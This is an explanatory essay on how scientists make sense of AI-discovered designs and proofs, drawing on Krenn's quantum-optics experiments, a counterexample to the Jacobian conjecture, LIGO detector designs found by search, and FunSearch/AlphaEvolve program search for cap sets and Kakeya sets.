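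In 2021 Krenn's group began designing experiments with a program called PyTheus, which represents them as graphs like those above. His student Sören Arlt used it to look for the best way to swap entanglement. The result looked nothing like the 1993 design. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The group then confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the design entangles particles with no shared past. It is also simpler than Zeilinger's. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) lists it as a "very surprising" form of swapping, because it needs neither the two entangled pairs nor the joint measurement.

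The four-crystal design above shows how that is possible. Suppose the crystals and paths stay the same, but every photon in b and c is horizontal. When all four detectors click, either crystals 1 and 2 fired, which puts horizontal photons in a and d, or crystals 3 and 4 fired, which puts vertical ones there. The photons in b and c are the same either way, so they don't reveal which crystals fired. The photons in a and d are therefore in a superposition of both being horizontal and both being vertical, although no crystal sends a pair to a and d.

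In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported successfully entangling two photons as the design intended, with no earlier entanglement and no joint measurement (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Entangling independent particles by path identity*). They didn't have to detect both helper photons, which goes further than the sketch above. Krenn is a co-author, so the test was not run entirely by outsiders, but it could still have shown that the design was wrong.

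### A counterexample in 216 characters

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939, is about maps that turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, one can undo the map locally, meaning that no two nearby points land in the same place. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. This is true in one dimension, where such a map is a straight line.

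In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had used Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, and he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. A news story reposted by Human Progress puts the length of the counterexample at 216 characters. It sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

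- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant has to be constant, and a short calculation gives −2. The map also has to send different points to the same place, and it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so F₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, while F₂ and F₃ are zero. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. Checks in the proof language Lean appeared within a day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map independently in another proof language, Isabelle.

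None of this explains why such a map exists. Its determinant could have had degree 18, with more than 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) remarks that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand but it's "much harder to see ...".

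Within two days mathematicians had found a geometric explanation of the counterexample. Terence Tao then wrote his own version, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), using little algebraic geometry and as few seemingly miraculous steps as he could manage. He looks for a map that can be undone locally, sends some different points to the same place, and starts from a space that is ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates.

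1. Multiply a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et². The product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been L, with the other two making up Q. The same cubic therefore comes from three different pairs (L, Q), so multiplication sends different points to the same place.

2. Remove a trivial ambiguity. Doubling L and halving Q doesn't change the product. Tao fixes the scale by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they have a root in common, so the requirement also keeps L's root apart from Q's roots.

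3. Show that one can undo the multiplication locally. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly. Since L's root is apart from the other two, it's clear which root still belongs to L, and from that one can recover L and Q.

4. Get down to three dimensions. L and Q have five coefficients, and the condition on the resultant leaves four dimensions. That four-dimensional space is not ordinary space in other coordinates. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has an s²t coefficient of 1, which means ad + bc = 1. The properties from steps 1 and 3 survive.

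5. Show that what remains is ordinary three-dimensional space. If a isn't zero, the two conditions give d and e once a, b and c are known. The danger is at a = 0, where one can't divide by a. There the conditions become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Tao then writes b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²u. With this choice the divisions by a cancel, and d and e are polynomials in a, y and u. These three numbers can take any values, so they are ordinary coordinates.

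Writing the coefficients of LQ in terms of a, y and u gives the machine's map, apart from trivial changes of variable.

The construction also explains the three points, whose coordinates look arbitrary without it. The target (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and each point corresponds to one choice of L. A reader who sees this can make another example by replacing the cubic with s²t − t³ = t(s − t)(s + t) and working out the three pairs. They give the points (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26), which all map to (−1, 0, 0).

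Apart from changes of coordinates, Tao could have taken any of three kinds of slice in step 4, and only one gives ordinary space. He can verify this by calculation but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. The two-dimensional conjecture was still open when he wrote. This account also doesn't show how the model found the map, since mathematicians worked out the explanation afterwards.

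Weinreich objects that Tao's digestion is itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. That goes further than Tao's disclosure, which says that he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Readers can check the steps regardless of who thought of them first. Weinreich's more general worry, which is harder to answer, is that people come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, and that they will lose that way of understanding if machines write both the proofs and the explanations. Tao did write this argument out, as an exercise for himself.

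### A way to work, and what it costs

Researchers should confirm a surprising result using a different method before trying to explain it, because they can otherwise spend weeks explaining a bug. Running the same simulator again may only repeat its mistake, so the separate analysis of the swapping design was worth doing.

The next task is to write out why the result seemed impossible and find the step that fails. Krenn's limit of nine dimensions rested on the unstated assumption that each crystal makes one pair. Physicists had likewise assumed that swapping needs entangled pairs and a joint measurement. The Jacobian conjecture had no accepted proof to check for a false premise, so mathematicians had to look instead for a familiar operation with the right properties, which turned out to be the multiplication of polynomials.

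Older work often contains an idea related to the solution, sometimes in a neighbouring field. When Rana Adhikari's team at the California Institute of Technology used Krenn's software to improve the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, one design added a three-kilometre ring that circulates the light before it leaves the instrument. The team took months to make sense of it and concluded that it probably relies on ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. According to Quanta Magazine, the design would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive. Researchers who find a related idea may still have to extend it to fit the solution. Mandel's experiment involves one pair of photons, so the group still had to work out what overlapping paths would do with two pairs.

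The next step is to build a new instance by hand, changing something that the supposed principle treats as unimportant. Krenn's group thought the number of photons didn't matter. If it had worked out one six-photon case in full, it would have seen the stray term before publishing.

The time needed to work out the principle varies a lot. The Jacobian counterexample took two days, with many specialists working on a famous problem with help from AI. For MELVIN's ten-dimensional design, Krenn recalls a few days of discussion with Zeilinger after the program's run in 2014. But according to Scientific American, he was still puzzling over the printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016. The group published the principle that October, and the correction came in 2017.

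## Removing parts until the structure of a design can be seen

MELVIN's designs took weeks to understand partly because they were long, randomly assembled sequences of optical parts. Some parts did nothing, and it was hard to tell from the order of the parts why the photons ended up entangled. To deal with both problems, Krenn's group later wrote programs that describe an experiment as a graph, from which a person can read the quantum state, and that delete whatever the experiment doesn't need.

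### Reading a quantum state from a graph

The group's first graphs had a point for each photon path and a line for each crystal. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, extended these graphs to many more kinds of experiment and built Theseus around them. A line now stands for any source that can emit a pair of photons, one into each path the line joins. The colour at each end of the line gives that photon's mode, such as its polarisation. The line's weight is the amplitude for emitting the pair. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives a probability, but amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two can cancel.

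Experimenters often keep only the events in which every path delivers one photon. Each perfect matching is one way for this to happen, since it touches every point exactly once. The colours at the points determine which term of the quantum state the matching produces, and the product of its lines' weights is the amplitude. If several matchings produce the same term, their amplitudes add.

Four points a, b, c and d have three perfect matchings: a–b with c–d, a–c with b–d, and a–d with b–c. If all six lines have colour 0, all three matchings produce the term 0000, and its amplitude is

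w(ab)·w(cd) + w(ac)·w(bd) + w(ad)·w(bc).

If each matching has its own colour, 0, 1 or 2, and every weight is 1, the state becomes |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩, apart from an overall factor. It has no other terms because there are no other perfect matchings. This is a three-dimensional GHZ state, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger.

A graph also leaves out details that don't affect the state. Each experiment corresponds to exactly one graph, but the same graph can describe an arrangement of beam splitters, a chip or a row of overlapping crystals.

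### Why six photons are harder

Six points have 15 perfect matchings, since the first point can join any of five others, the next free point can join any of three, and the last two must join each other. A three-dimensional GHZ state needs only three of the 15, but choosing any three brings in at least one more, as happened with the group's own six-photon design.

To see why, give three perfect matchings the colours 0, 1 and 2. No two of them can join the same pair of points, because swapping that one line between them would produce a term of mixed colours. The lines of colours 0 and 1 therefore form a hexagon whose sides alternate in colour. Number its corners from 1 to 6. The lines of colour 2 have to pair up the corners without using any side. Since there are three odd corners, at least one of these lines must join an odd corner to an even one. The only such lines that aren't sides run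 straight across the hexagon, say from 1 to 4. This leaves corners 2 and 3, and corners 5 and 6. A side joins each pair, one in colour 0 and the other in colour 1. Together with the line across, these two sides make a perfect matching of three colours, which is an unwanted term.

*Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* credits Bogdanov with the general result that only the four-point graph reaches three dimensions when all weights are positive and at most one line joins any two points.

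With negative or complex weights, the unwanted terms might cancel. For six photons and three colours there are 3⁶ = 729 possible terms, and 726 must vanish. Each term's amplitude is a sum of 15 products, and there are 135 weights to adjust. Krenn and Xuemei Gu conjectured that no choice of weights works, and that no graph with more than four points can exceed two dimensions. The conjecture was still open in October 2026, despite cash rewards and extensive computing.

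In *Krenn-Gu conjecture for sparse graphs* (2024), Chandran, Gajjala and Illickan proved the conjecture for graphs that can be disconnected by removing at most two points. For sources that always emit two photons of the same colour, a computer-assisted proof rules out three dimensions with six photons and four dimensions with eight. *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* shows that such sources can't reach n − 2 dimensions with n photons, for any n above four. None of these partial results settles the problem with 135 weights. A counterexample would be a new experiment, and a proof would save people from searching for one.

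### How Theseus prunes

Theseus starts with far too many sources and removes them one at a time.

1. Join every pair of points with a line for every combination of colours. For four photons and two colours, that makes 6 × 4 = 24 lines.
2. Adjust the weights to minimise the loss, which is (1 − F) + α·Σ|w|. F is the fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the state matches the target. The second part, in which α is a constant below 1, pushes weights towards zero, so that lines with little to do stand out.
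3. If F is above 0.95 and no weight is too large, delete a line. Theseus can take the weakest line, pick at random, or pick at random with odds that depend on the weights.
4. Optimise the remaining weights again. If the fidelity is still high enough, keep the deletion and go back to step 3.
5. If it isn't, try again from different starting weights. After a set number of failures, stop and return the last graph that worked.

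For the state |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, this reduces the graph from 24 lines to four, which form a ring with two lines of each colour. The group's own four-crystal design has the same ring. Deleting one more line would remove one of the state's two terms, and no adjustment of the other weights could then raise the fidelity above one half.

Step 4 matters because the remaining lines can often compensate for the deleted one. But it requires a new optimisation after each deletion, which is practical only if optimising is fast. Theseus took under 15 minutes to find as many kinds of three-photon entanglement as MELVIN had found in 150 hours, and within two hours it had found 76 of the 81 possible kinds.

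The group then asked Theseus for a three-dimensional GHZ state of six photons, and it returned one that was almost perfect. Its trick is easy to apply by hand to the three layers of crystals that gave the stray term 121200. The three crystals that produce that term (e–f, a–c and b–d, one from each layer) are turned down to a weight w below 1, and the other six stay at 1. Each wanted term uses one of the weakened crystals, so its amplitude is w, while the stray term uses all three and has amplitude w³. With w = 1/2 the fidelity is about 98%, although the wanted events become a quarter as frequent. The fidelity would reach 100% only if the rate fell to zero, so the design doesn't contradict the conjecture. Krenn and colleagues extended the trick to more photons and more dimensions without running the program again.

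They did the same with *heralded* entanglement, in which clicks in extra detectors show that an entangled pair exists without destroying it. However, the extra detectors can all click when no pair has come out. Theseus's three-dimensional design has six extra detectors. Three photon pairs are enough to set them all off, while a correct event needs four pairs and so happens less often. The pruned graph showed two ways for all six to click with no pair coming out, and these cancel because their amplitudes have opposite signs. The amplitudes for each wanted term add up.

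Nobody had used that cancellation before, according to the group, and it drew graphs for any number of dimensions without further calculation. Krenn and Champion recall that the solution they generalised was for qubits, which have two dimensions, but the 2020 paper starts from three. In either version, people used one pruned solution to solve cases that the program had never been given. That is good evidence of understanding, though these people had worked with such graphs for years and judged their own success. (Krenn's group has since had a language model do some of the generalising, by writing code that produces a whole family of designs.)

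The group released PyTheus, its successor to Theseus, as open-source software. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* shows that the same graphs can describe many kinds of experiment. One of the hundred is the entanglement-swapping design that Krenn doubted even though he could see its graph, so a readable solution can still take some work to accept.

### From quantum optics to gravitational waves

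Gravitational-wave detectors are a harder test, because a person cannot read a detector's sensitivity from a simple graph. LIGO sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms to detect tiny differences in their lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates that ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts. Each layout has its own distances, reflectivities and other settings.

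They therefore built one large template that contains many layouts. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical part surrounded by four mirrors. Lasers and sources of squeezed light feed the grid from three sides. Squeezed light has less noise in one property and more in another. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 settings and a 5×5 grid has 463. A fully transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so changing the settings can also add or remove parts.

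Their program, Urania, runs 1,000 optimisations at a time on a shared pool of designs, while separate routines simplify designs in the pool. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The objective measures sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because searches that used fewer tended to return useless designs with narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies tested.

For comparison, the team optimised more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people, for each target, so a design that beats this version must have a better layout, not only better settings. The team reports 50 such designs, although its breakdown by target adds up to 59. It published them in a collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo.

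The early outputs "looked like alien things or AI things", Adhikari told Quanta Magazine. To make the best ones readable, the team first set each mirror and beam splitter to fully transparent or fully reflective and kept the change if it barely reduced sensitivity. It also removed unnecessary gaps between parts. These automatic steps usually removed most of the lasers and squeezed-light sources.

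For the rest of the clean-up, the team also had to replace parts with simpler ones. Where a section carried laser light but almost no signal, they replaced it with a laser of the same strength and phase. Where two mirrors formed a short cavity that only shifted the phase of the light, one mirror could replace both. People have to know what a section does before they can replace it with something simpler. The team then optimised the settings again.

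### What the team could explain

Krenn and colleagues explain three designs. These and most of the others they examined have an unusual L-shaped core, with lasers feeding the arms from the side and a beam splitter at the corner. When the team replaced the core of one design with Voyager's, the response to gravitational waves stayed the same. This suggests that the design's higher sensitivity doesn't come from the core, though the core does allow weaker lasers. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed a similar layout decades earlier. *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity* (2026) describes a tabletop experiment on a related layout, also proposed by people.

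The design for general use has a three-kilometre cavity between the core and the detector. This appears to be the added ring that Adhikari's team needed months to make sense of. The team's explanation starts from a source of noise in every such instrument. Light pushes on the mirrors, so random changes in its amplitude move them and add noise to its phase, which carries the signal. If a is the noise in the amplitude, p is the original noise in the phase and h is the signal, the light comes out with

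- amplitude noise: a
- phase: p − K·a + h

where K depends on the frequency. A detector that measures the phase plus K times the amplitude gets p + h, and the noise from the moving mirrors is gone. The long cavity shifts different frequencies by different amounts, so that the detector measures the right mixture for each one. Physicists call this variational readout.

The team checked this explanation in the simulator and found that amplitude noise hardly reached the detector at any frequency. Unlike the textbook version, the machine's version sends a little light from the cavity back into the instrument, which makes the design 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be with the cavity closed off.

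Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, from Adhikari's own group, explains the general-purpose design differently. In this account, light passes through an internal arrangement that partly cancels an effect of the arm cavities, which widens the range of frequencies the detector can pick up. The two mechanisms are different, but both could be present. Someone could test how much each contributes by disabling them one at a time in the simulator.

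A detector with 10 to 15% more range, the gain that Adhikari estimated, covers 33 to 52% more space and should pick up that many more events.

For the design meant to detect supernovae, the team found the important mechanism by removing a physical effect instead of a part. The design contains a cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so light can easily move them. In the simulator, the team made all the mirrors infinitely heavy so that light could not move them. They compared the two versions and found that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding relatively little noise. The team recognised this as a new form of a known effect, the optical spring.

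The third design targets the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, and the team calls it the least intuitive of the three. To make the design simple enough to explain, the team gave up half its sensitivity, which reduces the volume of space the detector can observe by a factor of eight. The explanation therefore applies to a considerably worse detector than the one Urania found.

Many of the tricks in the other designs were still "completely alien" to the researchers when the work appeared in a journal in 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light (*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*). Many still seem to be unexplained. In a May 2026 talk, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch argued that understanding such designs will take new tools for interpretation and analysis.

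*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, and within hours found better designs than direct optimisation had produced in five days. The same approach could make it faster to try many deletions, but it also adds to the number of unexplained designs.

Some designs come out simpler without a separate clean-up step. Feng, Ni and colleagues used language models to improve the search procedure in *ADAPT for Science* (2026). In one detector, the light in three branches faded to almost nothing during the optimisation, and the resulting design scored much better than a design from a standard optimiser that kept those branches. This difference narrows down where to look for the reason for the better score, but doesn't explain it.

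### What pruning can get wrong

A pruned design may not be the simplest one, even if no single part can be removed from it. The following eight sources also produce |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ exactly. The label a0–c1 means a source that sends a photon of colour 0 into path a and one of colour 1 into path c.

| Sources | What they contribute |
|---|---|
| a0–b0, a1–b1, c0–d0, c1–d1, all with weight 1 | 0000 + 1111 + 0011 + 1100 |
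| a0–c1 with weight 1, b0–d1 with weight −1 | −0011 |
| a1–d0 with weight 1, b1–c0 with weight −1 | −1100 |

Removing any source in the top row eliminates a wanted term. Removing any other source brings back an unwanted term, and no adjustment of the remaining weights can eliminate it while keeping both wanted terms. A ring of four sources produces the same state without cancellation, but deleting sources from these eight can't lead to that ring because it needs sources that aren't among them. Someone who insisted on a perfect state would therefore have to stop at these eight and might conclude that the principle was cancellation.

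It therefore helps to prune several times, starting from the full graph and deleting in a different order each time, and to look for patterns the results share, since their parts may differ. Six different rings of four sources produce this state. No source appears in all six, but the colours alternate around every ring.

A part can also matter even if its settings are small. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that changing one setting in a detector, such as the reflectivity of a mirror, can shift the detector's properties by up to ten orders of magnitude. Removing a part is therefore a safer way to test whether it matters than looking at the size of its settings.

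Pruning also removes parts that are useful only for reasons missing from the objective. A backup part does nothing until something else fails, so pruning under perfect conditions will remove it. The Urania team had a related problem when its simplified designs turned out to have unacceptable thermal noise, which the original objective did not include. The team had to optimise them again, raising the minimum cavity length from ten centimetres to five metres. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which are less affected by thermal noise in the mirrors.

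A design that can't tolerate small errors may be impossible to build. Krenn and colleagues tested their three simplified designs by changing the settings slightly and then readjusting whatever an operator could adjust, such as laser power. The readjustments could make up for most errors in a single setting. But some beam splitters need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1%, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity, which adds that nobody has built any of the designs yet. The team didn't run these tests on the unsimplified designs, so it isn't known whether the discarded parts had made them more tolerant of errors. The team suggests including robustness in the objective of a future search. Pruning would then be more likely to keep parts that improve tolerance.

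## Searching for general rules in place of single solutions

Pruning produces one clean design, but a person must still work out how it extends to other cases. A search can do part of that work if it looks for programs that can build solutions of any size, because the pattern then appears in the program itself.

Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, use polygons to show how a general rule differs from a single solution. A list of seven corners describes one seven-sided figure, but a program that moves forward one step and turns left by 360/N degrees, repeating this N times, can draw a regular polygon with any number of sides. They call such a program a *meta-solution* because it gives the right solution for every problem in a class.

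Searching over programs can also save computation, even though asking a language model for a new program takes far more computation than changing one number in a list. Short programs tend to produce orderly solutions, which are often the best ones, so the search can succeed with far fewer candidates.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried Google DeepMind's FunSearch on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. Three digits add up to zero modulo 3 exactly when they are all the same or all different.

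For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any of the other five lists would complete a forbidden triple. For instance, 22 would complete 00, 11, 22, and 02 would complete 00, 01, 02. The largest cap set for n = 2 has four lists, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are around 3^1600 possibilities, far too many to try.

FunSearch doesn't ask the language model for a whole program. People write a fixed skeleton, which starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the priority function, which gives each list a number. The loop has four steps:

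1. The system picks two earlier priority functions, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version inside the skeleton. It discards versions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid collection, and scores the others by the size of the cap set.
4. The system stores the new version with its score and goes back to step 1.

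The published results took about a million samples from the language model. The system keeps several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it restarts the worse half of these populations using the best programs from the others.

If every list has the same priority and the skeleton considers them in numerical order, it selects exactly the lists that contain no 2s. For n = 8, that is 2⁸ = 256 lists. FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512 lists, more than anyone had found before, although only four of 140 runs reached 512.

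The winning function checks whether digits at equal distances from the two ends of a list match. With this clue, Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction. The construction shares some properties with the best possible cap set for n = 6, which has 112 lists and was known by the 1970s.

### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow as n increases. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another gives a larger cap set, so the sizes multiply. The four lists for n = 2 therefore guarantee 4 × 4 = 16 for n = 4, and so on, a growth rate of 2 per digit. The 112 lists for n = 6 guarantee a rate of about 2.196 (the sixth root of 112). FunSearch's 512 lists guarantee only 2.181, so they don't improve the growth rate.

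The best rates come from *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is another collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. Every list has the same number of non-zero digits, and no two lists have them in exactly the same positions. For any three lists, there must be a position where the three digits are either 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a non-zero digit. If each list has 12 digits, seven of them non-zero, there are 792 ways to choose the non-zero positions, so a full-size set has 792 lists.

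FunSearch found a full-size set of this kind, which raised the proven growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code and found that, with the positions numbered from 0 to 11, a position mattered only through its remainder after division by 4. The code treated positions 0, 4 and 8 as one group, 1, 5 and 9 as another, and so on.

This suggested a symmetry, which the researchers confirmed on the set itself. Rotating the digits in positions 0, 4 and 8 of any list in the set, while leaving the rest alone, gives a list that is also in the set. The same is true of the other three groups.

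The symmetry makes the search much smaller. The rotations sort the 792 lists into 40 families, so a search that assumes the symmetry needs to choose only 40 lists and rotate them to get the rest. With 24 positions and 17 non-zero digits, it needs to choose about 2,500 lists instead of 346,104. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reran FunSearch on symmetric sets only, and it reached sizes that had been impractical before.

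| Search | Positions and non-zero digits | Guaranteed growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record, using logic solvers | – | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, unrestricted | 12 and 7, full-size set | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 15 and 10, full-size set | 2.219486 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 24 and 17, partial set of 237,984 lists | 2.2202 |

Most of the gain came after people had read the code. It was the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756.

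The symmetry may come partly from the search. FunSearch favours short programs, and a symmetric set takes less code to describe than an irregular one. The new bounds show that symmetric sets can be very good, but sets without the symmetry could be even better. The code also doesn't explain why this symmetry should help avoid forbidden triples.

### One construction for many primes

FunSearch evolves 10 to 20 lines of code. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve hundreds and needs thousands of language-model samples instead of millions. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", where it evolves programs that look for the best object of one size, and a "generalizer mode", where it must write a single program that works for any size. In generalizer mode, the score depends on how well the program does across many sizes.

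They used the second mode to look for small Kakeya sets. For a prime number p, the available points are all (x, y, z) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps round at p. A line starts at one point and keeps adding the same step, which sets its direction. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to build one from as few points as possible. For p = 5, there are 125 points and 31 directions. Without overlaps, 31 lines of five points would need 155 points, so some lines have to share points.

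One of AlphaEvolve's constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4, and count 0 as a square. The set consists of:

- all points where y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both squares modulo p
- the points with x = 0 where y + z² is a square modulo p
- the points with x = 0 and z = 0

These rules say exactly which points to include, but it isn't obvious why the set contains all the lines it needs. The reason is that one can complete the square. Start at (0, y₀, z₀) and take t steps in the direction (1, b, c), which leads to (t, y₀ + bt, z₀ + ct). The two expressions in the first rule become:

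- t² + (b + c)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g)
- t² + (b − c)t + (y₀ − z₀ + g)

We can always choose y₀ and z₀ so that the last terms are ((b + c)/2)² and ((b − c)/2)², since there are two equations and two unknowns. With this choice, the expressions are (t + (b + c)/2)² and (t + (b − c)/2)². Both are squares at every step, so the whole line is in the set. The second rule gives lines in the directions (0, b, 1) in the same way, and the third gives the one remaining direction, (0, 1, 0).

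This also explains the approximate size. About half of the numbers modulo p are squares, so about a quarter of all the points satisfy both conditions in the first rule. The constant g isn't needed for the lines, because y₀ can offset any change in it; g only affects how much the pieces overlap. For p = 5 the set has 53 points, and with g = 0 it would have 55.

To get exact sizes, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's constructions to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system. For this construction, the formula is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, which correctly gives 53 when p is 5. They compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes. In one case they also used another system, AlphaProof, to translate Deep Think's proof into Lean. The mathematical gain was small, since the formula for an earlier construction's size already had the same first two terms.

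People contributed more to a related problem about Nikodym sets. Such a set must contain a line through every point, though the point itself may be missing from the set. AlphaEvolve's first promising construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added some randomness, which led to a better construction than any previously known. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, wrote a separate paper about it.

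AlphaEvolve's programs generalised better on some problems when the researchers let it see its best previous solutions only for small sizes. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas. But a rule can still do well for the wrong reason. When they asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published Nikodym construction, it slightly improved on it by adding tricks that happen to work for small primes. Such an improvement may disappear at larger sizes.

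### Programs for families of quantum experiments

Arlt and colleagues in Krenn's group trained a language model to write a program directly from a few examples. A computer can easily calculate what state an experiment produces, but finding an experiment that produces a given state is much harder. The researchers therefore made their training data by generating random Python programs that describe experiments, running each one for three sizes and calculating the resulting states. They then trained the model to produce each program from its three states.

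Generating the 56 million training examples took about 50,000 hours of processor time. The model has 133 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind chatbots.

The programs add photon-pair sources one at a time, which amounts to drawing the group's graphs line by line. GHZ states, in which all the photons are in mode 0 or all are in mode 1, need only a short program. In simplified Python, it could look like this:

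```
def setup(N):
    n = 2*N + 4                          # number of photons
    for i in range(0, n, 2):
        source(i, i+1, mode=0)
        source(i+1, (i+2) % n, mode=1)   # the last source closes the ring
```

For N = 0, the program gives the same kind of ring of four sources that Theseus found by pruning. Each increase in N adds two photons and two sources. In a ring of any size, only two choices of sources put exactly one photon in every path: all the sources in mode 0, or all those in mode 1. A reader can therefore see that the program works at every size without simulating any of them.

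The group chose 20 classes of quantum states that physicists had already studied for other reasons. For each class, it gave the model the states with four, six and eight photons. The model then had four hours to write programs, enough for 800 to 2,500 attempts. The group also ran the programs for larger sizes and kept the best one for each class.

| Result of the best program | Number of classes |
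|---|---|
| Correct for the three examples and the larger sizes | 6 |
| Correct for the three examples, but wrong for larger sizes | 6 |
| Wrong for at least one of the three examples | 8 |

Researchers had already worked out general rules for four of the classes, and the model found rules for all four. It also solved two of the 16 classes that had no known rule. Nobody knows whether the other 14 can be solved with the number of photons and kinds of source the group allowed.

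*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports the same totals for the published version: 20 classes and six valid rules, two of them new. She adds that for one class with a known rule, the model found a completely different one. Nobody had built the new designs in a laboratory when she wrote in April 2026.

One of the new rules produces states in which no two neighbouring photons are both in mode 1. Certain atoms behave similarly, since one excited atom can keep its neighbours from becoming excited. The four-photon version has five terms, 0000, 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1010, and its last photon is a helper that is always in mode 0. The six-photon version has 8 terms, and the eight-photon version has 13. The other new rule produces the lowest-energy states of the Majumdar–Ghosh model, which describes a chain of tiny quantum magnets.

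The experiments for both classes contain a block of sources that repeats as the number of photons grows. The block comes from the lines inside the program's loop, so it's easy to find. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) calls this the main advantage of code, since researchers can see which structures repeat and which constraints matter.

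### Right for three sizes, then wrong

The model wrote a program for a class called Dyck 1, named after Dyck words, which are strings of balanced brackets such as (()) and (). The program produced the correct state for all three examples but not for the next size.

Dyck words show how three examples can mislead. There are 2 Dyck words with four brackets, 5 with six and 14 with eight. These three complete lists fit a rule that includes every balanced string, but they also fit a rule that allows brackets to be nested at most four deep, because eight brackets can't go any deeper. The two rules first differ at ten brackets, where there are 42 balanced strings and the second rule leaves out ((((())))). Code for the second rule could be just as readable as code for the first.

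Beyond the three examples, the model's program still produced valid quantum states, which random arrangements of sources usually don't, but they were not the Dyck states. At every size, its experiments also included crystals that contributed nothing to the state. The programs for the two new classes included no such crystals. One example isn't enough to show that unneeded crystals are a sign of a wrong rule, but they are a good reason to look at the code more closely.

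Training with four or five examples would rule out some wrong continuations but never all of them, as with the formulas for Strassen's seven. The model's output also depends on the random programs in its training data. Arlt and colleagues suggest that physicists examine the six unexpected continuations, because some might describe interesting states that nobody has studied.

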